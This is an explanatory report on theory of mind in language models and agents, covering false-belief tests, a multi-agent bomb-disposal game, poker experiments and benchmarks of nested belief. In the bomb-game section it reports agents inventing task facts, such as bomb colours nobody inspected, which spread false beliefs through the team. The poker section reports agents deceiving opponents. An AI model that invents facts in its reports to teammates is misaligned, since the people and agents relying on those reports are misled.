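# Theory of mind in language-model agents: belief reasoning, long tasks and cooperation

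## Theory of mind, nested beliefs and language-model agents

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff brought the term into use in 1978 by asking whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then built tests of it for children, and more recently researchers have given those tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether the models have theory of mind began to matter in practice when developers started running them as agents, which take actions, see the results and often share a job with other agents. An agent that misjudges what its partner has seen may fail to pass on a fact the partner needs.

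The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The listener must then say where Sally will look for her marble when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Young children often point instead to the box, where they know the marble is.

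Psychologists call this a false-belief test. Sally's belief must be false for the test to distinguish a child who follows her beliefs from one who only follows the marble. If she had watched Anne move it, both children would correctly answer "in the box". *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* recounts that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the format in 1983 with a story about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. The Sally and Anne version followed in 1985. Experimenters usually also ask where the object was at first and where it is now, to identify children who have lost track of the story.

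The story is harder if Sally looks back through the door on her way out and sees Anne moving the marble, without Anne noticing. Sally now knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know that Sally saw her. Schoolchildren heard much the same story, with a toy, a wardrobe and a bed, in the study *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*. According to *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, children typically pass the original version at about five and the harder one at about seven.

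### Counting the levels

In this report, the order of a belief question is the number of minds nested in it. A plain question of fact has order zero. "Where will Sally look?" is first-order because it depends on Sally's belief about the marble, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order because it depends on Anne's belief about Sally's belief. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this numbering in a set of test stories, each with five questions, from zeroth to fourth order.

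Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count orders differently in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They treat the mind of whoever is answering as the first, so all their numbers are one higher. The 2026 journal version of their paper gives "I think you believe" as an example of the second order, while "I think that you think" is a first-order thought in *Shall I Trust You?*, a paper on children and robots. Subtracting one converts their figures, so their most striking result, that GPT-4 beat adult humans on "sixth-order" statements, is a fifth-order result.

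| Question about the story in which Sally peeks | Right answer | Order | Order as Street and colleagues count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Box | 0 | 1 |
| Where does Sally think it is? | Box | 1 | 2 |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | Basket | 2 | 3 |
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks Sally thinks it is? | Basket | 3 | 4 |

A question's order describes only its wording. A question can name four minds and still depend on a single event that all four witnessed, so *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a separate "effective order".

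### From language model to agent

A language model on its own receives a text prompt, produces a continuation and retains nothing of the exchange. To make an agent, a developer wraps ordinary program code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness writes a prompt containing the task, the available actions and a description of what the agent can currently observe. The model returns text that names an action. The harness carries out the action in a game, a web browser or a folder of code, and puts the result, such as a new view of the room or an error message, into the next prompt. The cycle then repeats with no human in between.

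The agent can use a memory only if it is in that prompt, which has a maximum length. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, one of the models that Street and colleagues tested, the limit was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Newer models accept far more, but on a long enough task the harness still has to drop old material, shorten it or store it for later retrieval.

Sending a message is an action that adds text to another agent's next prompt. Two agents running on the same model therefore share all their general knowledge but none of their recent experience. In most of these experiments, saying that an agent "knows" where something is means that the information is in its prompt.

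Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, must open a locked chest in the workshop. The key is in a kitchen drawer. Each agent observes only the room it is in. Both start in the kitchen and see the key. After Blue goes to the workshop, Red moves the key to a shelf. Red's prompt now has the key on the shelf, but the latest mention of it in Blue's prompt has it in the drawer.

Blue is in Sally's position, but nobody asks Red where Blue will look. Red has to notice on its own that Blue's information is out of date, then use a turn to send a message. If Red assumes Blue already knows what Red knows, it sends nothing and Blue returns to an empty drawer.

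Suppose Red does send the message and Blue reads it. Blue now knows where the key is, but Red has no sign of that. Whether Red knows that Blue knows is a second-order question. If Red doesn't know, it may repeat the message, or set off for the workshop with the key while Blue is walking back to fetch it. A one-word acknowledgement from Blue would prevent both, but Blue has a reason to send it only if it considers whether Red knows that Blue has read the message.

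In this kind of situation, which researchers call partial observability, each agent sees only part of the world, so the agents know different things. If both agents saw everything, and each knew that the other did, every question about a belief would have the same answer as the corresponding question of fact, and neither agent would need to track beliefs.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Papers on such agents often call a behaviour emergent, a word with two distinct meanings. In one, an ability is emergent if it appears without any training aimed at it. Kosinski (2023) used the word this way in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, describing skill at reasoning about other people's beliefs as a by-product of training a model to predict the next word. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if the training data covers the subject, and Kosinski's argument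 relies on that data including many stories about people with mistaken beliefs.

In the other meaning, a property is emergent if a group has it and no single member does. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term this way for behaviours that arise when many agents interact freely and begin to cooperate or enforce norms. A property can be emergent in one sense without being emergent in the other. If a developer trained two agents to divide a job between them, the division of labour would be a property of the pair, but it would be planned. Arithmetic that a single model picks up from text is emergent only in the sense that nobody planned it.

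### The dispute of 2023

The claim that theory of mind had emerged in the first sense, as a by-product of training, started a debate that still shapes how researchers design their tests. Kosinski tested models on 40 false-belief stories. Half resembled Sally's, with an object that moves while someone is away, and half involved a container with a misleading label. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch, to reduce the chance that a model could recall the answers. Scores rose with each release, from about 40% for the GPT-3 model of May 2020 to 70% for its successor of January 2022, 90% for the GPT-3.5 model of November 2022 and 95% for GPT-4. Kosinski argued that either these models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have used for decades do not measure it.

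Ullman (2023) replied within weeks of the first preprint, before GPT-4 was released. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered each in four ways. In one original story, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". The model correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". When the bag was made of clear plastic, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, the probability was 98% when the story said that Sam cannot read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a probability of 99%, though Mark had moved the cat himself.

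The failures depended on the exact text of the prompt. With the transparent bag, the model gave "popcorn", the correct completion of "She loves eating", a probability of 58%. An earlier draft of the paper had reported a failure on this prompt, which Ullman traced to a stray double space that made the model answer "chocolate".

Ullman argued against averaging the eight failures with the dozens of successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It should not get a score of 99% on multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorized the small products without learning how to multiply.

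Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, then made the test much stricter. Each false-belief story now had three companions in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam opens the bag before reading the label. Each of these four stories also had a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Every version came with one question about the facts and one about the belief, so a model had to answer 16 questions correctly to earn credit for one task. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would now fail, and one that chose between the two words at random would pass about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75%, about the level of a six-year-old.

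These figures resolve much of the disagreement. Ullman was right about GPT-3.5, whose high score came largely from stories in which the character held a false belief. GPT-4, which Ullman had not tested, mostly held up against controls very similar to Ullman's alterations. Kosinski also objected, fairly, that a handful of chosen examples cannot establish a failure rate. He added that a model might fail on a see-through bag because it does not understand transparency, but this does not explain failures on the stories in which Sam cannot read or Mark moved the cat.

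Ullman argued that one can trust theory-of-mind tests with children and still doubt what a pass shows about a machine, because a child has encountered orders of magnitude less language and has fewer ways to get the right answer without theory of mind.

### From stories to games

One such route is memory, since language models learn from enormous collections of text and psychologists have been publishing false-belief stories since 1983. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the older sets of test questions. Street and colleagues wrote new stories and left them out of their 2024 paper so that future models could not train on them. The journal version includes the stories as supplementary material, so a high score from a later model would be weaker evidence than GPT-4's was.

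New stories can still contain surface cues to the answer. He and colleagues found that in earlier collections of computer-generated stories, the right answer was always one of the last two containers, or one of the only two. A model could rule out the other options without attending to any character. The Sally–Anne question can be answered with an even simpler rule, by naming the place the object was moved from.

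Recent work on the internal workings of language models suggests that they solve theory-of-mind tasks with something between rote memory and a dedicated faculty for reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. They found a set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that track whether a representation still matches the world. The same pattern appeared when the representation was a photograph, which has no beliefs, and in tasks without any natural language. The model therefore does more than repeat memorized stories, and at least part of what it does is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether some other part is.

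Games and shared tasks avoid some of these problems. In a story test, the model reads all the relevant facts and then answers a question about a character's belief. In a game, the model has to notice for itself that a partner lacks a fact and act on that rather than only state it.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a small game of this kind in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two models each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one fits both loosely and one is a common word unrelated to either. In one condition, only the first player learns the other's profession, and both players know this. The sensible choice is then the word that suits the second player's profession, since the second player has no basis for guessing anything about the first.

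Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this almost every time. Most of the others, largely open models of 31 billion parameters or fewer, did so in only about 20 to 30% of games. Matches usually failed because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one, as if its partner could also see both professions.

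## Tracking what others know during a game

The word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues ends after one choice. In a longer game, every move and message can change what each player knows, so an agent has to keep updating its view of what its teammates know while it works on the task. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test language models this way, in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*. They wrote a text game about bomb disposal, had teams of three agents play it, and asked the agents during play what their teammates knew.

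The agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, have 30 rounds to find and defuse five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb has a sequence of one, two or three colours, and the team must apply wire cutters of those colours in order. Nobody knows a sequence until an agent in the same room uses a turn to inspect the bomb. Alpha carries red and green cutters, Bravo green and blue, and Charlie blue and red, so a bomb with all three colours needs two agents. A defused bomb earns 10 points per colour. Two bombs have one colour, two have two and one has three, so the maximum score is 90.

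On its turn, an agent moves to an adjacent room, inspects a bomb or uses a cutter. It can also send a message, which goes to both teammates. It sees the contents of its own room, the score and where its teammates are, but not what they do or find out, so agents can share discoveries only by message.

The agent writes its action and its message in a single reply, before it sees the result of the action. So it can announce that it is about to inspect a bomb, but it can't report the colours until its next turn.

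### One round and two questions

In the example map in the paper's appendix, the rooms are numbered 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Room 0 connects to all the others, and hallways also join 5 to 6, 6 to 8 and 8 to 3. All three agents start in Room 0, where they find bomb 1.

Suppose Alpha inspects the bomb and sends a message saying that it is doing so and that the others should search elsewhere. Bravo moves to Room 5 and Charlie to Room 6. Alpha learns that bomb 1 needs a single blue cut, but it has no blue cutter, and Bravo and Charlie, who each have one, have just left. In round 2 Alpha can tell them the colour, and either can then return in one move because both rooms adjoin Room 0.

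After each action, Li and colleagues asked the agent that had just acted whether a particular teammate knew the result. Suppose they question Alpha after Charlie has read the first message. A first-order question is whether Charlie knows the sequence of bomb 1. The answer is no, because Alpha has not yet reported it. A second-order question is whether Charlie is aware that Alpha knows the sequence. The better answer is yes, because Alpha announced the inspection. To answer either question, Alpha has to work out what Charlie has seen and read.

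The researchers also asked agents what they called introspection questions, which were about the agent's own knowledge, such as whether it knew what was in a given room. These questions require no reasoning about another mind and test whether an agent has kept track of the game at all.

### Scores and speed

Li and colleagues presented their results in December 2023, but they used models from March of that year, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (which the paper calls ChatGPT). Much stronger models have since replaced both. All three agents in a team ran on the same model. Each agent's prompt held the rules and the previous two rounds, within a limit of 4,096 tokens, so an agent couldn't see anything earlier unless someone repeated it.

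The researchers gave some GPT-4 teams a belief record, a written summary of the game that the agent updated after each observation. It covered where the agent's teammates were, which rooms connected, what the agent knew about each bomb, who carried which cutters and what actions the agent could take. The researchers wrote the first version to show the format, and the model made all later updates. An entry could stay in the prompt long after the round it came from had dropped out. Later agents for long tasks have developed this idea further.

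The baselines were agents trained on this game by reinforcement learning for 45 million steps, a conventional planning program, and a team that acted at random.

| Team | Average score (out of 90) | Average rounds used | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.3 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief record | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained agents | 90 | 11.0 | – |
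| Planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | – |

ChatGPT never defused all the bombs. It beat the random team by about five points, when the random team's own scores had a standard deviation of 14.7, but Li and colleagues still credit it with basic competence. GPT-4 defused every bomb, though it nearly ran out of time. With the record, it needed fewer than half as many rounds and came close to the trained agents, which is impressive for a model with no practice at the game. The planner's six rounds are not a realistic target for either, because the planner starts out knowing where the bombs are and directs all three agents.

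There were only three trials per condition, each with a new map and new bombs, but the gap of 16 rounds is several times larger than the variation between trials, which is enough to believe that the record helped. How it helped is less clear. The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%, but that explains only part of the improvement. If each agent produced one action per round, a GPT-4 team made about 61 valid actions per game without the record and 32 with it. Teams without a record were therefore also wasting many of their valid actions, perhaps by going back to rooms that an agent had already searched.

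The record lists teammates' locations and tools but has no entry for what a teammate knows. Li and colleagues suggest adding one as a next step. The 12.3 rounds are therefore evidence that remembering the state of the game helps, but they provide little evidence on whether modelling other minds does.

The paper describes four conditions but gives no results for ChatGPT with a belief record. A weaker model might have filled its record with mistakes, which stay there as long as correct entries do. The sample record in the appendix lacks the hallway between Rooms 3 and 8 that appears in the sample rules. If both describe the same map, an agent relying on that record would travel between those rooms through Room 0, taking two moves instead of one.

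### Leadership and misinformation

In the teams with belief records, Alpha took charge and gave the others sub-tasks. Li and colleagues also saw agents help each other, settle conflicting plans and share what they had found. The prompt described the agents as a team with the goal of maximising its score, but it did not include a leader or a way to divide the work. These behaviours are emergent in the sense that nobody trained the models for them.

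The evidence for Alpha's leadership comes from reading the transcripts and is illustrated with examples. The researchers did not count how often Alpha led or check whether teams with a leader finished sooner. Alpha is also the first player in the list, and its name is a common word for the dominant member of a group. Swapping the names would have been an easy way to test how much of the leadership came from the name.

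In one of the two recurring kinds of failure in the transcripts, agents overlooked rules that were in their prompts. They tried to walk between rooms with no hallway between them, or to use cutters they did not have. The map and the list of tools were near the beginning of the prompt, far from the request for the next action at the end. The belief record repeated these facts closer to that request, which is probably why invalid actions became rarer.

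In the other, agents invented facts about the task. They searched for bombs that the team had already defused, or stated the colours of a bomb that nobody had inspected. These false beliefs can spread to the whole team, because a teammate in another room can't check a claim without going there.

An ordinary failed move can also mislead the team. In one game Alpha told the others that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach, and the move failed after the message had gone out. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8. Alpha did not know them, but Charlie might believe that it did because of the message, or might notice from the list of locations that Alpha had never arrived. GPT-4 with a belief record replied that Charlie might assume Alpha "would eventually learn about the contents", which overlooks the failed move. The question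 was hard for people as well. The human annotator's reference answer starts out discussing Room 8 and ends up discussing Room 5.

Li and colleagues blame the invented facts mainly on the lack of a belief record, and cite the halving of invalid actions as support. But that figure mostly measures the other failure. An agent that makes up a bomb's colours in a message breaks no rule, so the invention is not counted as an invalid action. The paper does not count inventions separately, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the record reduced them.

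### What the agents' answers show

The accuracy of the answers rose with the stronger model and again with the belief record.

| Type of question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

These figures may not measure how deeply each model reasons about minds. GPT-4 without a belief record scored 4.3 points higher on second-order questions than on first-order ones, though second-order questions nest one more mind. The difference may be chance, which is hard to judge because the paper does not give the number of questions. The game also gives a reason to expect such a difference. Alpha needs to know where Charlie has been to decide whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5, but it can often decide whether Charlie knows that Alpha knows by checking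 its own last message. In one published example, GPT-4 with a belief record gave the justification that Charlie was aware "because I mentioned in my previous message that I was moving to Room 5".

ChatGPT's 11.6% is surprisingly low. The questions invite a yes or a no, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If the annotators marked only the yes or no, ChatGPT was wrong almost every time. A model with no grasp of second-order beliefs would not normally do so badly. More likely, ChatGPT tended to give one answer when the other was usually right, or the annotators marked it down for poor explanations. In the first case, some of GPT-4's large lead could come from a different answering habit. The paper does not report how often "yes" was correct, which one would need to know to rule this out.

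The marking also doesn't distinguish missing information from poor reasoning. To decide what a teammate knew, the annotators considered whether the teammate was in the room at the time, had visited it before or had received a message about it. They could consult the complete history of the game, while the agent had only two rounds of it. Suppose Charlie visited Room 5 early on, and six rounds later the researchers ask Alpha whether Charlie knows what is there. Alpha may reason correctly from the history it has and still say no because it has lost the record of the visit. The annotators would mark that answer wrong.

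Much of the improvement from the belief record probably came from agents forgetting less. Accuracy on first-order questions rose by 20 points, but accuracy on questions about the agent's own knowledge, which need no theory of mind, rose by 17. If the record had mainly improved reasoning about other minds, accuracy should have risen most on second-order questions, which demand the most of that reasoning, but it rose by only five points. The teams with a record also played much shorter games, so their agents had less to forget.

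The most important limit is that the researchers asked the agents questions that nobody asks in ordinary play. Alpha could answer correctly that Charlie has not heard about the blue bomb and then fail to send the message. Li and colleagues did not check whether agents that answered correctly also acted on their answers. The best-scoring teams were also the fastest, but a stronger model or a better memory would improve both score and speed, even if neither affected the other.

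Some newer tests close this gap by scoring the action itself. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which covers 28 models, an agent shows that it understands a teammate's belief by choosing the right move. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), agents send characters to different rooms so that what the characters see there gives them certain beliefs. The most recent models could do many of these tasks but had more trouble when the beliefs were false or more deeply nested.

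Current models would probably exceed the 2023 figures on the bomb game, since they can take far longer prompts and make fewer elementary mistakes. It is less safe to assume that they are better at belief reasoning in general. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* builds classic belief experiments into an interactive game, and the leading reasoning models did significantly worse in these experiments than older models.

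### Learning about an opponent in poker

Poker players try to hide what they know, whereas the bomb-disposal agents had reason to share it. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players. A player wins either by showing the best hand or by betting until everyone else gives up. A player who notices that an opponent folds under pressure, or bets heavily only with strong cards, can profit from this over many hands.

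A poker experiment released in April 2026 tested whether language-model agents develop such models of their opponents through extended play. Three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, played each other for 100 hands. The experimenters varied whether agents could keep a file of notes, which they read and rewrote between hands, and whether they received advice on poker strategy. Agents without notes were instructed not to create any files. Each of the four combinations ran for five sessions.

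To measure theory of mind, the experimenters had a model grade the agents' notes on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the notes contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent |
| 1 | A frequency, such as how often someone folds |
| 2 | A trait, such as "aggressive" |
| 3 | A prediction that depends on the situation |
| 4 | A plan of action based on the opponent's habits |
| 5 | The opponent's view of the agent itself |

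The agents with notes reached levels 3 to 5, and those without stayed at 0 in every session. With five sessions in each group, this complete separation gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can produce. Deception based on a reading of the opponent appeared only in sessions with notes. Strategy advice did not change the levels reached, but it made the deception more precise. The experimenters concluded that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, and that such behaviour can emerge from interaction without explicit training or prompting.

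The levels do not support such a strong conclusion, because the graders assigned them by reading the agents' notes, and agents without a file had no notes to grade. The experimenters graded 2,950 snapshots, and the ten sessions with notes could have produced at most 3,000 (three agents, 100 hands each). Almost all the graded text therefore seems to have come from agents with files, and the zeros for the other agents seem to result from the grading method. Those agents might still have reasoned about their opponents before each bet. Grading the reasoning of all the agents would have tested that.

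The claim about prompting is also overstated. Even the agents that received no strategy advice were instructed to play poker and track their opponents, so what they wrote was partly a response to that instruction.

A note can also reach a high level without considering another mind. "Folds 30% of the time" is a statistic about behaviour, and an agent could write the same kind of note about a slot machine. A level 3 note might say that a player who bets early and then stops probably has a weak hand, which is an inference about hidden cards. Only level 5 clearly requires the agent to consider what its opponent believes. The grading itself looks fairly sound, since a second model, GPT-4o, regraded 127 of the snapshots and agreed closely (weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

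The experimenters also compared the agents' opening decisions with a chart of cautious, conventional poker. Agents with notes followed it 67% of the time and those without 79%, which the experimenters took as a sign that the agents with notes were exploiting particular opponents. But under the chart, a player enters the betting with only the best 15% to 25% of hands, while good players at a table of three enter with about half, so departing from it may just be better poker. Winnings can't show which explanation is right, because all three players in a session had the same kind of memory, and whatever one gained from its notes another lost.

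*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested more directly whether notes about opponents help. Three models played ten sessions of ten hands starting with notes from an earlier tournament, and ten more with the same deals and a blank notebook. The earlier notes improved GPT-5.4's result by about 115 chips per session, on a starting stack of 1,000, but lowered Kimi K2's by about 109 and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 43. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few hands of a game that depends so much on luck. Still, two of the three models did worse with notes, which counts provisionally against the idea that memory is sufficient for useful opponent modelling.

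In the main tournament, Singla and colleagues seated seven models at one table for 1,000 hands and scored how well each read its opponents. Half the score reflected how differently a model acted towards different players, and half reflected how specific its written comments about them were. Grok 4 scored highest, with 0.46 out of 1. A perfect score would require completely different behaviour towards each opponent, but a sensible player folds bad cards against everyone, so 0.46 is better than it sounds. As in the April experiment, the models were told to profile their opponents, so the scores do not show what they would do unasked. The written half of the score also needs some caution, because *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions departed from their own reasoning.

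Luck is much less of a problem in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models play 900,000 hands in pairs. The researchers divided the play into runs of 100 hands and dealt each run twice, swapping the players' cards the second time. The prompt contained the full history of the run, including both players' private cards from every finished hand, so that the models could learn about each other. GPT-5.2 won the most and was the only model to finish ahead of every opponent.

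The design is well suited to studying adaptation, but the published poker results cover total winnings and betting styles without comparing early and late hands. This makes Grok 4's results hard to interpret. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, yet it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Grok 4 may have adapted to GPT-5 mini's weaknesses as they played. But it also re-raised far more often than any other model, and a fixed habit of betting aggressively could have beaten a weak player just as thoroughly. Running the same matches with the history removed would help to distinguish these explanations.

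## How many levels of nested belief models can follow

The questions in the bomb game went no deeper than second order. In 2024, language models appeared able to go much further. Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words each and had five models judge statements about them true or false. For comparison, 29,259 people in Britain each read one story and judged one statement. GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly, and people judged 90% correctly. On the most deeply nested statements, which the paper calls sixth-order, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%.

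That last gap is weak evidence. Street and colleagues tested only 14 statements at each order, under four slightly different conditions. GPT-4 got 52 out of 56 right and people got 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the human score, they counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who judged it were right, so 82% is the score of a majority vote and doesn't measure how often one person would succeed.

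The scores don't fall steadily with depth either. On the three deepest sets of statements, GPT-4 scored 73%, 82% and 93%, while people scored 82%, 98% and 82%. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process for very deep nesting, and that GPT-4 could have learned the resulting pattern from human writing. Each set has 14 statements, so a simpler explanation is that some sets happened to be easier.

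In June 2023, He et al. had reported much worse results on HI-TOM, a set of stories that have five characters and often include lies. GPT-4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at fourth order when an answer counted only if all the lower-order answers about the same story were also correct. GPT-4 also tended to give the same answer at every order. About 60% of its fourth-order answers repeated its first-order answer to the same story, though the two correct answers matched in only 22% of cases.

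*Mind Your Theory* (2024) attributes such failures to the complicated reasoning the stories require rather than to a lack of theory of mind. It proposes testing this by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o for the order of each question. It argues that a model that can name the order but not answer the question has recognised that it must consider other minds, so its failure must have another cause. But a model can name the order by counting the people in the question, without following what any of them believes.

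### Counting events instead of minds

You et al. argued in October 2026 that the number of minds in a question is a poor measure of its depth. One of their examples is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four are in the kitchen when Dan moves the cake from the table to the fridge, and each can see the others watching, the answer is the fridge. Leaving out Ben, or Ben and Carol, would not change the answer, because the same event determines it in every version.

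Now suppose that all four see the cake on the table, and then Dan leaves. Carol moves the cake to the fridge while Amy and Ben watch, and leaves too. Ben moves it to the oven in front of Amy and goes out. Finally Amy, alone, hides it in the cupboard. The same question now has a different answer at each stage as one adds the names:

| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Cupboard | 4. Amy hides it |
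| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Oven | 3. Ben moves it in front of Amy |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | Fridge | 2. Carol moves it in front of Amy and Ben |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Table | 1. All four see it |

You and colleagues call each shortened chain of names (Amy; Amy and Ben; and so on) a prefix. For a question with *k* names, let *s*₁ be the number of the latest event that settles the prefix with one name, *s*₂ the same for two names, and so on up to *s*ₖ for the whole chain. The effective order *r* is the number of different events in that list:

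*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}|, which is at most *k*.

In the first story, all four entries are Dan's move, so *r* = 1. In the second, the entries are events 4, 3, 2 and 1, so *r* = 4. A question has full effective order if *r* = *k*.

An event settles the one-name prefix if it changes that person's own belief. For longer prefixes, it also matters who knows who was watching. If Dan secretly watches through the window as Amy hides the cake, that event settles what Dan thinks Amy thinks, but not what Amy thinks Dan thinks, because Amy doesn't know Dan is there.

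Dan's peek also prevents a shortcut. Without it, a reader could ignore Amy, Ben and Carol, ask only where Dan thinks the cake is, and correctly answer "on the table". With it, that shortcut gives the wrong answer, because Dan believes the cake is in the cupboard while the right answer to the long question is still the table. A question with full effective order can still allow such shortcuts, so You and colleagues check for them separately.

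A reader can answer a question with an effective order of four without reasoning through four events, because only the event that settles the whole chain supplies the answer. In the cake story, a reader can find this event directly by looking for the last time all four people saw the cake together. You et al. acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish the minimum reasoning a question requires. It does ensure that every shorter version of the question depends on a different event, so a reader who drops a name from the end of the chain will look in the wrong part of the story.

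### How deep the older tests went

Only three (2.5%) of the 120 fourth-order questions in HI-TOM have full effective order, and another 89 depend on just one or two events. You et al. worked this out from the logs of the program that generated the stories. The share with full effective order is 9% for HI-TOM's third-order questions and 40% for its second-order ones. It is 36% in ToMi and 7% in ExploreToM, which both stop at second order.

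The most common reason in HI-TOM is that two people in the chain saw the same final event, as in the first cake story. Sometimes they left at different times, but nobody moved the object in between. In other cases, one character's announcement determined the beliefs at several layers at once. Messages may have had a similar effect in the bomb game, where GPT-4 without a belief record did no worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

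For 85% of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's true location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. Each question also appears twice, in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the answer key differs between the two copies. Both high and low scores on these questions are therefore hard to interpret.

You et al. also audited the test by Street et al., though less rigorously, because its handwritten stories have no event logs and a language model had to identify the event behind each layer. Street et al. had counted every mental verb in a statement, even when the verbs weren't nested. "Amy wants cake and Ben wants tea" has two such verbs, but neither person is thinking about the other. By the audit's count, statements at the two highest levels nest only three or four minds. "Fifth-order" therefore overstates GPT-4's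 best-known result, even though that label already subtracts one level for the respondent.

The average effective order at the highest level was 2.0, and no statement in the test had an effective order above three. In almost half of the true statements with three or more nested minds, the nested thought appeared directly in the story. GPT-4 matched the human majority on this test, and the audit doesn't change that result. But the test can't show that GPT-4 or the people could follow five or six levels of belief.

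### A harder test

To build a test that does require deeply nested beliefs, You and colleagues first decided who would see what, then wrote stories to fit. HOPTOM has ten basic plots, with secret observers, lies, misunderstandings and news that arrives late. Each plot has ten variants with different names, settings and objects, and each variant exists both as a narrative and as a dialogue. Each of these 200 texts comes with five "certified" questions of full effective order, from first to fifth. Each text also has four control questions, which have a lower effective order or an answer that a simpler question would also produce.

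The researchers queried four recent models in September 2026. The models answered in their own words, without extended thinking (long reasoning written out before the reply). Twenty people recruited through a Chinese survey panel answered the questions for three of the stories.

| Certified questions answered correctly | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
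| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average of the four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| People, from memory | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

Accuracy drops sharply between first and second order and again between third and fourth. The first-order scores are already low, given that GPT-4 did very well on simple false-belief stories in 2023. HOPTOM's plots are evidently hard to follow even when the question is about one person's belief, and this must also cause some of the failures at higher orders.

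Two models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. You et al. point out that in the certified questions, as in the cake story, the event that determines the answer comes earlier as the chain gets longer. At fifth order it is one of the first changes in the story, so a model that names an early location may be right. The rise may also be chance, since Claude Opus 5.5 went from 32 to 43 correct answers out of 200, and those 200 questions come from only ten plots.

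The human results don't show the limit of what people can do, because people could not reread a story while answering its questions, while the models had the full text in their prompts. Street and colleagues found that hiding the story made no significant difference, but their participants only had to judge one statement about a short text. In the HOPTOM study, each person answered nine questions per story in their own words. At fourth order, people got 42% of the control questions right and only 7% of the certified ones, so effective order seems to matter a great deal to people working from memory.

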